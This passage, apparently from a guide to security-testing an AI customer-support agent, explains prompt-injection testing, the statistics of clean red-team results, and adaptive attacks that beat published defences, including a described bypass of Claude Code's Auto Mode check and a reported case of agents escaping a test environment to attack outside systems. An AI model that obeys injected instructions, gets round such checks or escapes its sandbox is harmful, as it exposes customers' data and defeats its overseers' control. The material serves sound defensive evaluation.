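A third uncertainty is whether a repair removes the weakness or only blocks the testers' wording. Even in conventional software, one study found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. For AI systems, Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness with no known cure as a class and each specific attack as a member of it. Prompt injection would be the class, and the testers' email one member. The retailer can close the finding about that email, but it should keep prompt injection on its list of risks.

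Suppose the project team adds a filter for suspicious wording, and all 50 copies of the original email then fail. To find out whether the flaw remains, the testers should rephrase the instruction, translate it and move it to a delivery note. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that an agent behind such a filter may still treat untrusted text as an authoritative instruction.

If the team instead restricts each search to the verified sender's record, the testers can focus on that restriction by calling the search tool directly and forging a sender's address. They should also repeat the original emails, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and send some ordinary complaints to check that customers with cracked kettles still get refunds.

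### When AI systems do the testing

AI agents can now do a substantial part of a tester's work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a preprint that reviews the published evidence, concludes that by October 2025 agents had found, proved and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Within months, models that anyone can download reached similar autonomy in finding and proving them. The review doesn't cover what an intruder does after a vulnerability is proved real. It judges agents by the share of their reports that are correct, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities they miss in real software.

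Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten human professionals in penetration tests of a live network. Their own system, ARTEMIS, used a supervising model that assigned work to other agents. It came second, ahead of nine of the professionals. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were valid, while eight of the professionals reported no false ones. This version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The study highlights the $18 hourly cost of another version, but only 55% of that version's reports were valid.

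The agents and the people also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool by using its graphical interface, while ARTEMIS struggled with the interface and reported only minor problems. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional missed because they gave up when their browsers would not load its login page. The exercise was shorter than most penetration tests, and the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

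Laboratory experiments suggest that automated penetration testing can cost very little. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports tests on GOAD, a simulated company network built to be vulnerable. Three successive Claude models, each guided by a harness, made 27, 29 and 31 confirmed findings at $2.68 to $3.63 each. Without the harness, the newest model made only 18, at $8.26 each, partly because it spent money pursuing findings it had made up. The paper estimates that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage. It calls this comparison illustrative, because human testers also provide judgement and advice, and a deliberately vulnerable network makes automated testing look better.

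The results also depend on the difficulty of the target. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes PentestGPT v2, which took over four of GOAD's five main computers for about $28.50. In a 2025 hacking competition, it solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two hardest. Some earlier obstacles have become less important. The first PentestGPT most often failed because it lost track of its work. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) gave an older and a newer version a memory meant to prevent this, and found that the problem never occurred in the newer version's autonomous trials.

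The main benefit for the retailer is that it could afford to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or added a tool, since ten hours at $59 an hour costs $590. It would still have to pay someone to discard false findings and decide which real ones matter. None of these comparisons involved a customer-service agent with access to private records, so they don't show whether an AI tester would try planting an instruction in a delivery note. People should probably carry out the first test, with AI agents repeating and varying their attacks afterwards.

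AI testers also need stricter limits than a written scope. In the university study, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could shut them down. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, then attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The retailer should therefore run an AI tester only against the test copy, on a network that can't reach its real customers or anyone else's computers.

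## What a test with few or no successful attacks proves

Suppose the retailer keeps its first design, adds a filter for suspicious emails and hires the testers again. This time they send 300 malicious emails, and no customer's record reaches the testers' mailboxes. The project manager wants to write in the launch paperwork that the agent has a 0% attack success rate. That figure is accurate for the test, but the retailer needs to know how often other people's attacks would work.

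### The highest rate that a clean test leaves open

If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, a run of 300 failures would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the testers' result makes that rate hard to believe. With p at 1%, it would happen about 5% of the time, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and look for the p at which

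(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or who haven't yet had a disaster with a particular operation. They give the rule for samples larger than 30.

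For the retailer, 3/300 is 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting at least one record. The test result is therefore compatible both with an agent that never leaks and with one that will probably leak to a persistent attacker.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that 200 attempts at that rate include a success |
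|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how many attempts the testers make compared with the attacker. To bring the figure in the last column down to 5%, they need about 58 attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attempt the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 200 attempts, that is nearly 11,700. Two people writing emails by hand won't make that many attempts in a fortnight, though software might.

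A few successes raise the bound less than one might expect. One success in 300 puts it at about 1.6%, and three put it at about 2.6%. If the successes are data leaks, the bound hardly matters, because one leak is already reason for the retailer to stop the launch. It matters more for undeserved refunds, where the retailer can tolerate some losses and wants to know how many to expect.

However, the bound is a poor forecast. If the retailer expects 10,000 malicious emails a year and multiplies by 1%, it gets 100 leaks, but that is roughly the highest plausible number given the test, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire in later predictions and decisions. If one version of the agent has withstood 300 attempts and another has withstood 3,000, their bounds are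 1% and 0.1%. The difference reflects only the amount of testing, and the first version may be safer.

The paper recommends estimating the likely success rate of attacks from everything already known, then updating that estimate with the test result. The choice of starting point affects the result even when it is meant to assume no prior knowledge. After 300 attempts with no successes, two standard "uninformative" starting points give expected success rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

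Adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk. Suppose the testers send 100 injections through the email body, 100 through attachments and 100 through delivery notes, all without success. Each route has an upper bound of about 3%, and adding the three gives an upper bound of 9% for an attacker who tries every route. But if each route had a 3% success rate, all 300 attempts would fail in only about one in 9,300 such tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining these bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level used for each one.

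### Why attempts are rarely independent

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, which is seldom true of how testers work. They might write 12 emails and produce 25 variants of each. If the filter blocks one variant of an email, it will probably block the others too.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for this. If each group contains m variants and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the testers should divide their number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 emails then count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for formal reporting.

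An attacker's attempts aren't independent of each other either, because the attacker learns from them. If an email containing "ignore your instructions" gets no useful reply, the attacker rewrites it as a note from the warehouse. The chance of success rises as the attacker finds out what the filter blocks, so an estimate based on the first attempt's success rate can be far too low.

It can also be too high. Suppose the 1% rate means that one malicious email in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends the same email 200 times then has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating it doesn't change the result. But an attacker who sends 200 different emails will probably find one that works, and can then use it on every customer.

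Testers don't need this arithmetic for a permission check in ordinary code. The check returns the same result for the same request every time, so testers should focus on trying different kinds of request.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur's paper is mainly about a different way to weigh a clean test. It is a preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security vendor that may benefit if organisations demand more rigorous testing. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it.

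Kaur starts with two hypotheses. Under one, attacks succeed at an unacceptable rate p₁, and under the other at an acceptable rate p₀, which most of the examples set at half of p₁. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate by a likelihood ratio:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence, and a smaller ratio means stronger evidence of safety. If the retailer considers a 1% success rate unacceptable and 0.5% acceptable, 300 attack emails with no successes give a ratio of 0.22, which lowers the odds of the unacceptable rate relative to the acceptable one by a factor of about 4.5. If it is choosing between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.86, which barely changes the odds because the testers would probably have seen no successes at either rate.

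A test with no successful attacks can be very strong evidence when successes would otherwise have been common. In the earlier test, one malicious email worked in six of 50 attempts, a rate of 12%. If a repair did nothing, the chance that 50 more copies of that email would all fail is only about one in 600. Fifty failed repeats are therefore very strong evidence that the repair stops that email, but little evidence that it would stop a reworded one.

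Kaur calculates how many independent clean attempts an organisation needs before it can make claims of different strengths:

| What the clean result should do | Unacceptable rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the rate is unacceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a system with that rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
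| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

These numbers follow correctly from the formulas. The number of tests needed rises about tenfold with each column as failures get rarer. Of eight published test suites that Kaur examined, seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for the second claim at a rate of 1%. The largest had 2,100, too few for the same claim at 0.1%.

At some point, more testing becomes too expensive. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent attempts, a clean result can't halve the odds for failures rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur recommends that organisations facing such failures stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. For the retailer, that evidence could be a restriction on what the search tool can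 return.

Kaur claims that, at a failure rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis in this example. The tester would expect about five failures at that rate, so seeing only one is also reassuring. Kaur says separately that a reproduced failure establishes that the system can fail, which no number of clean attempts can disprove, so the comparison doesn't mean that a clean test can cancel out a confirmed leak.

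### How much evidence the retailer needs

The retailer can use the costs of its possible mistakes to calculate how small the likelihood ratio must be. Kaur defines L as the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing makes sense when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O).

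Suppose a leak would cost the retailer $2 million and a needless delay $20,000, so L is 100. If the retailer starts with even odds that the agent is unsafe, it needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean attempts when the unacceptable rate is 1%. If it already has good reasons to put those odds at one to ten, it needs a ratio of only 0.1, which takes 458 clean attempts.

The starting odds are a judgement, and a project manager with a deadline may set them too favourably. Writing them down before the test at least lets others object. The cost of a leak also depends on whose losses are counted, and the $2 million might leave out most of the harm to customers.

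### Why one adaptive campaign counts as one trial

A good tester sends one email, studies the reply and uses what they learn in the next, rather than sending 300 unrelated emails. Such a campaign is more likely to find a weakness, but its emails aren't independent attempts. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if the tester makes a hundred attempts. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes.

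When each campaign counts as one trial, there are too few trials to use the rule of three's shortcut, 3/n, but the equation behind it still works. If two testers each run an independent campaign and both fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 78%. Ten independent campaigns with no successes would lower it to 26%. The retailer has only two testers, and if they share notes, their campaigns count as one trial.

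A campaign can still provide a lot of evidence if it reliably distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones. Suppose the testers break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail to break a system, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 attempts without a success to give the same ratio when distinguishing a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But if the testers also break 85% of acceptable systems, their failure to break a system gives a ratio of only about 2/3. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is informative, because the attack may work on acceptable systems too.

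These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. The retailer could measure the first by giving testers *positive controls*, copies of the agent with a known weakness, and recording how often they find it. Even if they find it in nine copies out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 55%, and then a failed campaign only halves the odds. Kaur admits that the second percentage is even harder to estimate, because it requires systems already known to be acceptable.

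An error in the paper shows why it is worth checking the arithmetic. According to one caption, two example procedures differ by "two orders of magnitude" in the evidence they provide, but the figures above it are 3.17 and 2.92 bits. Even per campaign, the difference is only about fivefold. The error doesn't affect the main argument.

### What happened when attackers adapted

All these calculations apply only to the kind of attack the testers used. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of attacks puts no limit on the success rate of a different set, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. The prompts in two widely used benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real users' questions. But those questions came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can easily check how closely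 benchmarks match them.

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks, screened its input with a detector, or included a secret test in the process. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

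Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help the attack. Reinforcement learning scores each attempt by an attacking model and trains that model to score higher. Search attacks keep the most promising attempts and use a language model to rewrite them. The fourth family is human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. All four repeat a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them.

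The search attack targeted 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark that researchers also used to test CaMeL, with up to 800 attempts at each. Nasr and colleagues compared it with a standard attack template that comes with the benchmark:

| Defence and model | Success with the standard template | Success with the search attack | Median attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
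| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| No added defence, GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting, GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

Spotlighting marks text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted input, MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections, and PIGuard is a detector. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags a possible attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search attack beat MELON by finding text that told the agent to misbehave only if it was doing the user's original task. The medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never worked.

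The GPT-5 Mini rows are the clearest example of how a 0% success rate can mislead. The template attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. The 0% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL could be misleading in the same way.

The two success rates in each row measure slightly different things. The template's rate is for one standard text, while the search attack's rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts works. A rate of 99% means the attacker nearly always finds an email that works, which is what matters for a leak, not that 99% of the attacker's emails succeed.

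The human competition also had low success rates for some combinations of model and defence, yet Nasr and colleagues report that somebody beat every challenge. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode with MELON, and the published rate for a few other combinations is 0.0%. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, people collectively succeeded in 100% and the search attack in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two had lower rates than the search attack.

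Attacking the support agent would be harder in one respect, because the attacker would get less feedback. The search attack received the detectors' confidence scores, and competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who emails the retailer sees only the reply, if there is one. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-equipped attacker because they wanted to find out whether the defences could fail, not how much effort it would take, so the retailer shouldn't use their rates as a forecast. But a median of 14 to 74 attempts is few enough that an attacker with poorer feedback could need ten times as many and still be able to make them.

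The study left out CaMeL and other designs that fix the agent's plan in advance, because the attack would necessarily have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Several members of the team had also helped design CaMeL. The stated reason for the exclusion is sound, but the study therefore provides no evidence of how well those designs withstand attacks that stay within the plan.

It also doesn't show that detectors are useless. Nasr and colleagues note that they are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated attacks. The support agent would probably receive many of those, copied from websites by people who give up after one try. But most of the detectors in the study also interfered with ordinary work. PIGuard, for example, reduced the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

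### A later zero that did not last

A similar case arose in the summer of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. Its Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

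As Heaton describes it, Rehberger attacked the agent without instructing the model to do anything harmful. He asked it to summarise a page on a website he had set up so that the agent would download and unpack an archive. The archive contained an unfamiliar program, which the agent would not execute, so it wrote a short script of its own. However, it started that script from the unpacked folder, and the script loaded a malicious file named after a standard component.

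If the firm's 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 4%. Rehberger's result is far above both, but it doesn't show that the firm miscounted or that the formula is wrong, because the bounds apply only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios and his was a different kind. Repeating the same scenarios more times would have lowered the first bound without making his attack any less likely to work.

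### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often have no sound basis. They say the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Otherwise, a buyer who sees a rate of 2% for one product and 20% for another may have no good reason to prefer the first.

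Published studies break the first condition when they count success differently. In one, researchers reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded 89% of the time and an older method 31%. But they had given the new method 392 responses to each harmful request (eight samples from each of 49 settings) and selected the most promising one. The older method got one response. A request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could produce a large gap.

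Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition alone works. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, a model that an earlier study had ranked among the safest. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreaking method in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims to have a sophisticated attack should show that it beats simple repetition.

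The second condition fails if the test counts the wrong things. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering such requests raises a model's attack success rate but doesn't make the model unsafe.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. If its mistakes are mostly false alarms for one system and mostly missed successes for the other, it may report success rates of 60% and 46%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about the same for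 both systems.

In a small test with few successes, the judge's errors can decide the result. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a test with 25 multi-turn jailbreaks and an automated judge that is 92% accurate. Lempinen and colleagues found all nine models they tested vulnerable to some degree. Such a judge would make about two mistakes on average in 25 cases, so a score of two successes might mean none or four. Even with a perfect judge, seeing no successes in 25 independent cases would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 11% on the attack success rate. Lempinen and colleagues say that a single run isn't enough and let users choose how many times to repeat the test.

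The retailer avoids most errors of this kind by counting records that arrive in a mailbox. To compare two versions of the support agent, it should also give the testers the same number of attempts, the same information and the same stopping rule for each. Otherwise the comparison can mislead, as the results of a competition run by Nasr and colleagues show. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with a detector called PromptGuard. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The competitors differed in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the two rates don't isolate the detector's effect.

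### Rates measured in 2026

Cisco, which sells security products, published one of the larger recent comparisons in May 2026. It tested 15 models from five companies with 30,090 single adversarial messages, and with 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could continue after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports these rates among others:

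| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Across all 15 models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The models also ranked differently in the two tests. Grok's rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with its reasoning mode on. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco found no public benchmark or developer's document that disclosed such a difference. A retailer that relies on a published rate should therefore check that it will use the model with the same settings as in the test.

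Cisco attributes the gap to persistence, since real attackers don't stop at the first refusal. That is probably much of the explanation, but attacks on Nova Micro and two other Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations. If the conversations had only added more chances to the same attacks, no model's attack success rate could have fallen. The two tests must also have used different attacks, so the gap between them doesn't measure persistence alone.

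Small differences in the last column are unreliable too. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97. Claude's 16.2% is then compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 25%, a range that includes the figure for GPT-5.4.

The study has a more basic limitation for the support agent. Cisco attacked models directly, as a user would, but the retailer is worried about an email that makes its agent misuse its tools. A model that complies with a persuasive user may still ignore an instruction in a delivery note, and vice versa.

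Developers' own reports are closer to the retailer's situation. In every prompt-injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the new model was about as resistant as its predecessor, Opus 5, or more so. Anthropic tested agents without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the complete product may do better. The *System Card* also reports that Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to injections and refusal of malicious requests are evidently separate properties, so the rate for one can't be used to estimate the other.

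"Similar or better" also only compares the model with an earlier one. A buyer needs the success rate itself and the number of attempts behind it. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1% in one attempt, about 10% in ten and about 63% in 100. A supplier could honestly publish any of these figures, so the retailer should ask for all three, and ask whether the attackers adapted to the model's defences.

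A buyer should ask which other tests have been run on the model. PromptArmor, a security company, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in that claim, but if it is true, a buyer who consulted any other known benchmark of the model would have seen a success rate of zero.

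## What each activity has found and missed in practice

A retailer with money for perhaps three weeks of security work has to divide it between reviewing the design and attacking the system, and it would help to know what each has caught in the past. Researchers have run a few careful comparisons of detection methods on ordinary software. The evidence for AI agents is thinner and comes mainly from incidents and from testers' accounts of what they keep finding.

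### Nine versions of one website

*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) reports two searches for vulnerabilities in nine versions of the same small community website. A different professional team had built each version in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter read the source code, which took between 99 and 256 minutes per version, and confirmed each suspected vulnerability by writing a working attack. The researchers also ran Burp Suite, a tool that attacks a website automatically without seeing its code, and checked its findings by hand.

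Finifter found 71 vulnerabilities and the tool found 39. Only 19 were on both lists, for a total of 91. One badly written version had 33 of the 91 vulnerabilities and 18 of the 19 shared ones. Across the other eight versions, the two methods had only one of 58 vulnerabilities in common.

Finifter and the tool were good at finding different kinds of flaws. Finifter found every case of insecure password storage and weak session handling, and the tool found none. He also did better on flaws that let a user bypass a login or permission check. The tool found more SQL injection flaws and more cases where a website immediately sends an attacker's script back to a visitor's browser.

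The researchers also looked at the 20 vulnerabilities that Finifter had missed. In eight cases, he had found a similar mistake elsewhere in the same version, so he knew what to look for but overlooked it. Another eight were in the frameworks that the teams had built on, which he hadn't read. He may have lacked the knowledge to find the other four. A second careful reader might have caught the first eight, but not the ones in the frameworks unless someone had widened the review to include them.

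The overlap is a poor basis for estimating how many vulnerabilities both methods missed. The formula that can be used when two reviewers compare their lists of threats gives a total of about 146 vulnerabilities for all nine versions, but 738 if the badly written one is left out. It assumes that finding a vulnerability one way doesn't change the chance of finding it the other way, and these two methods tend to find different kinds.

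One result concerns design more directly. Seven of the nine versions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The other two were the only ones whose frameworks offered any protection against it. Where programmers had to remember to call a protective routine each time, they often forgot. In 30 of the 91 cases, they had used the right routine correctly elsewhere in the same program.

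Finifter and Wagner conclude that automatic protection works much better than protection that developers must remember to apply. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they tested 19 hypotheses and got three significant results, when they would expect about one by chance. Their conclusion is consistent with the retailer's decision to stop letting the model control the customer number.

### Four techniques on medical records

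*A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) compares four techniques on three electronic health record systems. In planned testing, people write test cases and then carry them out. In exploratory testing, they improvise. Automated attack tools such as Burp Suite work on the running system, and static analysis tools scan the source code without running it. No technique found every type of vulnerability, and different techniques found few of the same vulnerabilities.

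As expected, static analysis found the most implementation bugs, but planned testing found the most design flaws. This seems to contradict the usual advice that reviews find flaws and tests find bugs. A later count of the same data probably explains the result. Of the 137 planned test cases for each system, 58 dealt with logging and auditing, and 99 of the 136 vulnerabilities that planned testing found were logging failures. A tester can easily find a missing log once someone has written down that the system should keep one. Much of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the test plan, which is work similar to a design review.

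The later count comes from *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. The researchers called a vulnerability "more severe" if they judged that it posed a serious risk.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Missed by every other technique |
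|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static analysis tools | 823 | 142 | 822 |

Static analysis found 823 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities, or about 80%, and the other techniques found only one of those 823. Exploratory testers found more of the severe vulnerabilities than static analysis did. Each of the four techniques found at least one vulnerability that the others missed.

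The ranking of the techniques is less dependable than the finding that they overlap little. In Elder and colleagues' study, 62 students did the exploratory testing of OpenMRS and found about three vulnerabilities each, so a team of two would have found far fewer. In Austin and colleagues' earlier study, exploratory testing came last, with 13 vulnerabilities across all three systems. The studies also differed on speed. Austin and colleagues found the most vulnerabilities per hour with automated attack tools, while Elder and colleagues' students found a median of 2.4 an hour with exploratory testing and 0.53 with attack tools.

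Counts of findings can mislead. Static analysis reported 233 places in the OpenMRS code that were open to cross-site request forgery. An attack tool reported once that the application had no protection against such attacks, and a design reviewer would presumably have reported it once too. Comparing the three by number of findings would make static analysis look 233 times as productive, although all of these findings came from one design decision. Elder and colleagues reclassified the 233 as less severe.

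These experiments compared tests with the analysis of finished code, and none included an architecture review. A person who reads code mostly learns what the programmers wrote, not whether the agent needed access to 200,000 records. An architecture review differs from a penetration test even more than code analysis does, so I'd expect their findings to overlap little too.

Deciding whether to launch doesn't always require a complete list of vulnerabilities, however. Lin and colleagues report that all ten professionals in the university network test found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them administrator-level access, though at least one had only three valid findings. Any one tester's findings could have justified stopping a launch. AI red teams may not be so consistent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their results depend on who takes part, what instructions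 they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. They often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or time.

### The missing comparison for AI systems

No published study appears to have given one team an AI system's design and another team the running system, then compared their findings. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They used two applications that other people had built with deliberate weaknesses, so they had a list of known vulnerabilities to score against. One was VulnBank, an imitation bank with 63 listed vulnerabilities, ten of them in an AI customer-support feature.

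Adamov and colleagues gave architecture diagrams and descriptions to two threat-modelling tools and counted how many of the 63 vulnerabilities matched a threat in each tool's output. Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool covered 35 and missed all ten in the AI feature. ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, uses GPT-5 and catalogues of AI threats. It covered 46 from the diagram alone and 58, including all ten in the AI feature, when the researchers combined two runs with extra documentation.

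This is encouraging for design-stage work, because the tools never interacted with the running bank application. But the scoring was generous. A proposed threat counted if an expert thought it described the vulnerability or the condition that made it exploitable, and irrelevant threats carried no penalty, so a tool that proposes "prompt injection could expose customer data" for every chatbot will often be right. GPT-5 may also have seen both applications in its training data, although the researchers renamed the applications to reduce that risk.

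The result for Microsoft's tool is a caution for the retailer. STRIDE's six categories are broad enough to cover an injected email, as the support agent's review showed, but a person has to think of the injection, because a tool with a fixed library of conventional threats won't flag it.

Someone could run the missing comparison on VulnBank with fairly few resources. One team would review the diagrams, another would test the running bank for the same number of hours, and someone else would record which of the 63 vulnerabilities each team found. Until someone does this, claims about which activity finds more in AI systems rest on analogy with ordinary software and on testers' experience.

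### What testers of agents keep finding

NVIDIA's AI Red Team spent six months attacking agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. In July 2026 it described four recurring weaknesses in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. A design review could have caught much of this earlier, though not all of it:

| Weakness | What a reviewer could see in the design | What takes a running system |
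|---|---|---|
| The agent holds one employee's credentials but answers anyone on the internal network | Who can reach the agent and whose authority it uses | Whether the access check works |
| The agent's tools can run arbitrary code | A command-line tool on the list of tools | Less obvious routes, such as a settings file that another program later executes |
| Nothing restricts outgoing network connections | The absence of any rule | Whether the network enforces the rule |
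| Passwords and access tokens lie around in plain text | Where the designers mean to store them | Stray copies in command histories, settings files and code repositories |

A reviewer who lists every tool, the identity it uses and its permissions would find the first three weaknesses almost automatically. The fourth is harder to find because a diagram may show a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and provides them when needed, but omit a file containing an engineer's old token.

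NVIDIA also found that partial controls helped. Where the network blocked outgoing connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still extract credentials by getting the agent to include them in its chat replies. A reviewer who considers only network connections would miss that channel.

The most common defence NVIDIA's testers met was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first one's inputs or outputs. They reliably got past both, often just by saying that they were administrators or were debugging something. A design reviewer could reject such a defence without testing it, and the results of the adaptive attacks on published defences support the reasons for doing so.

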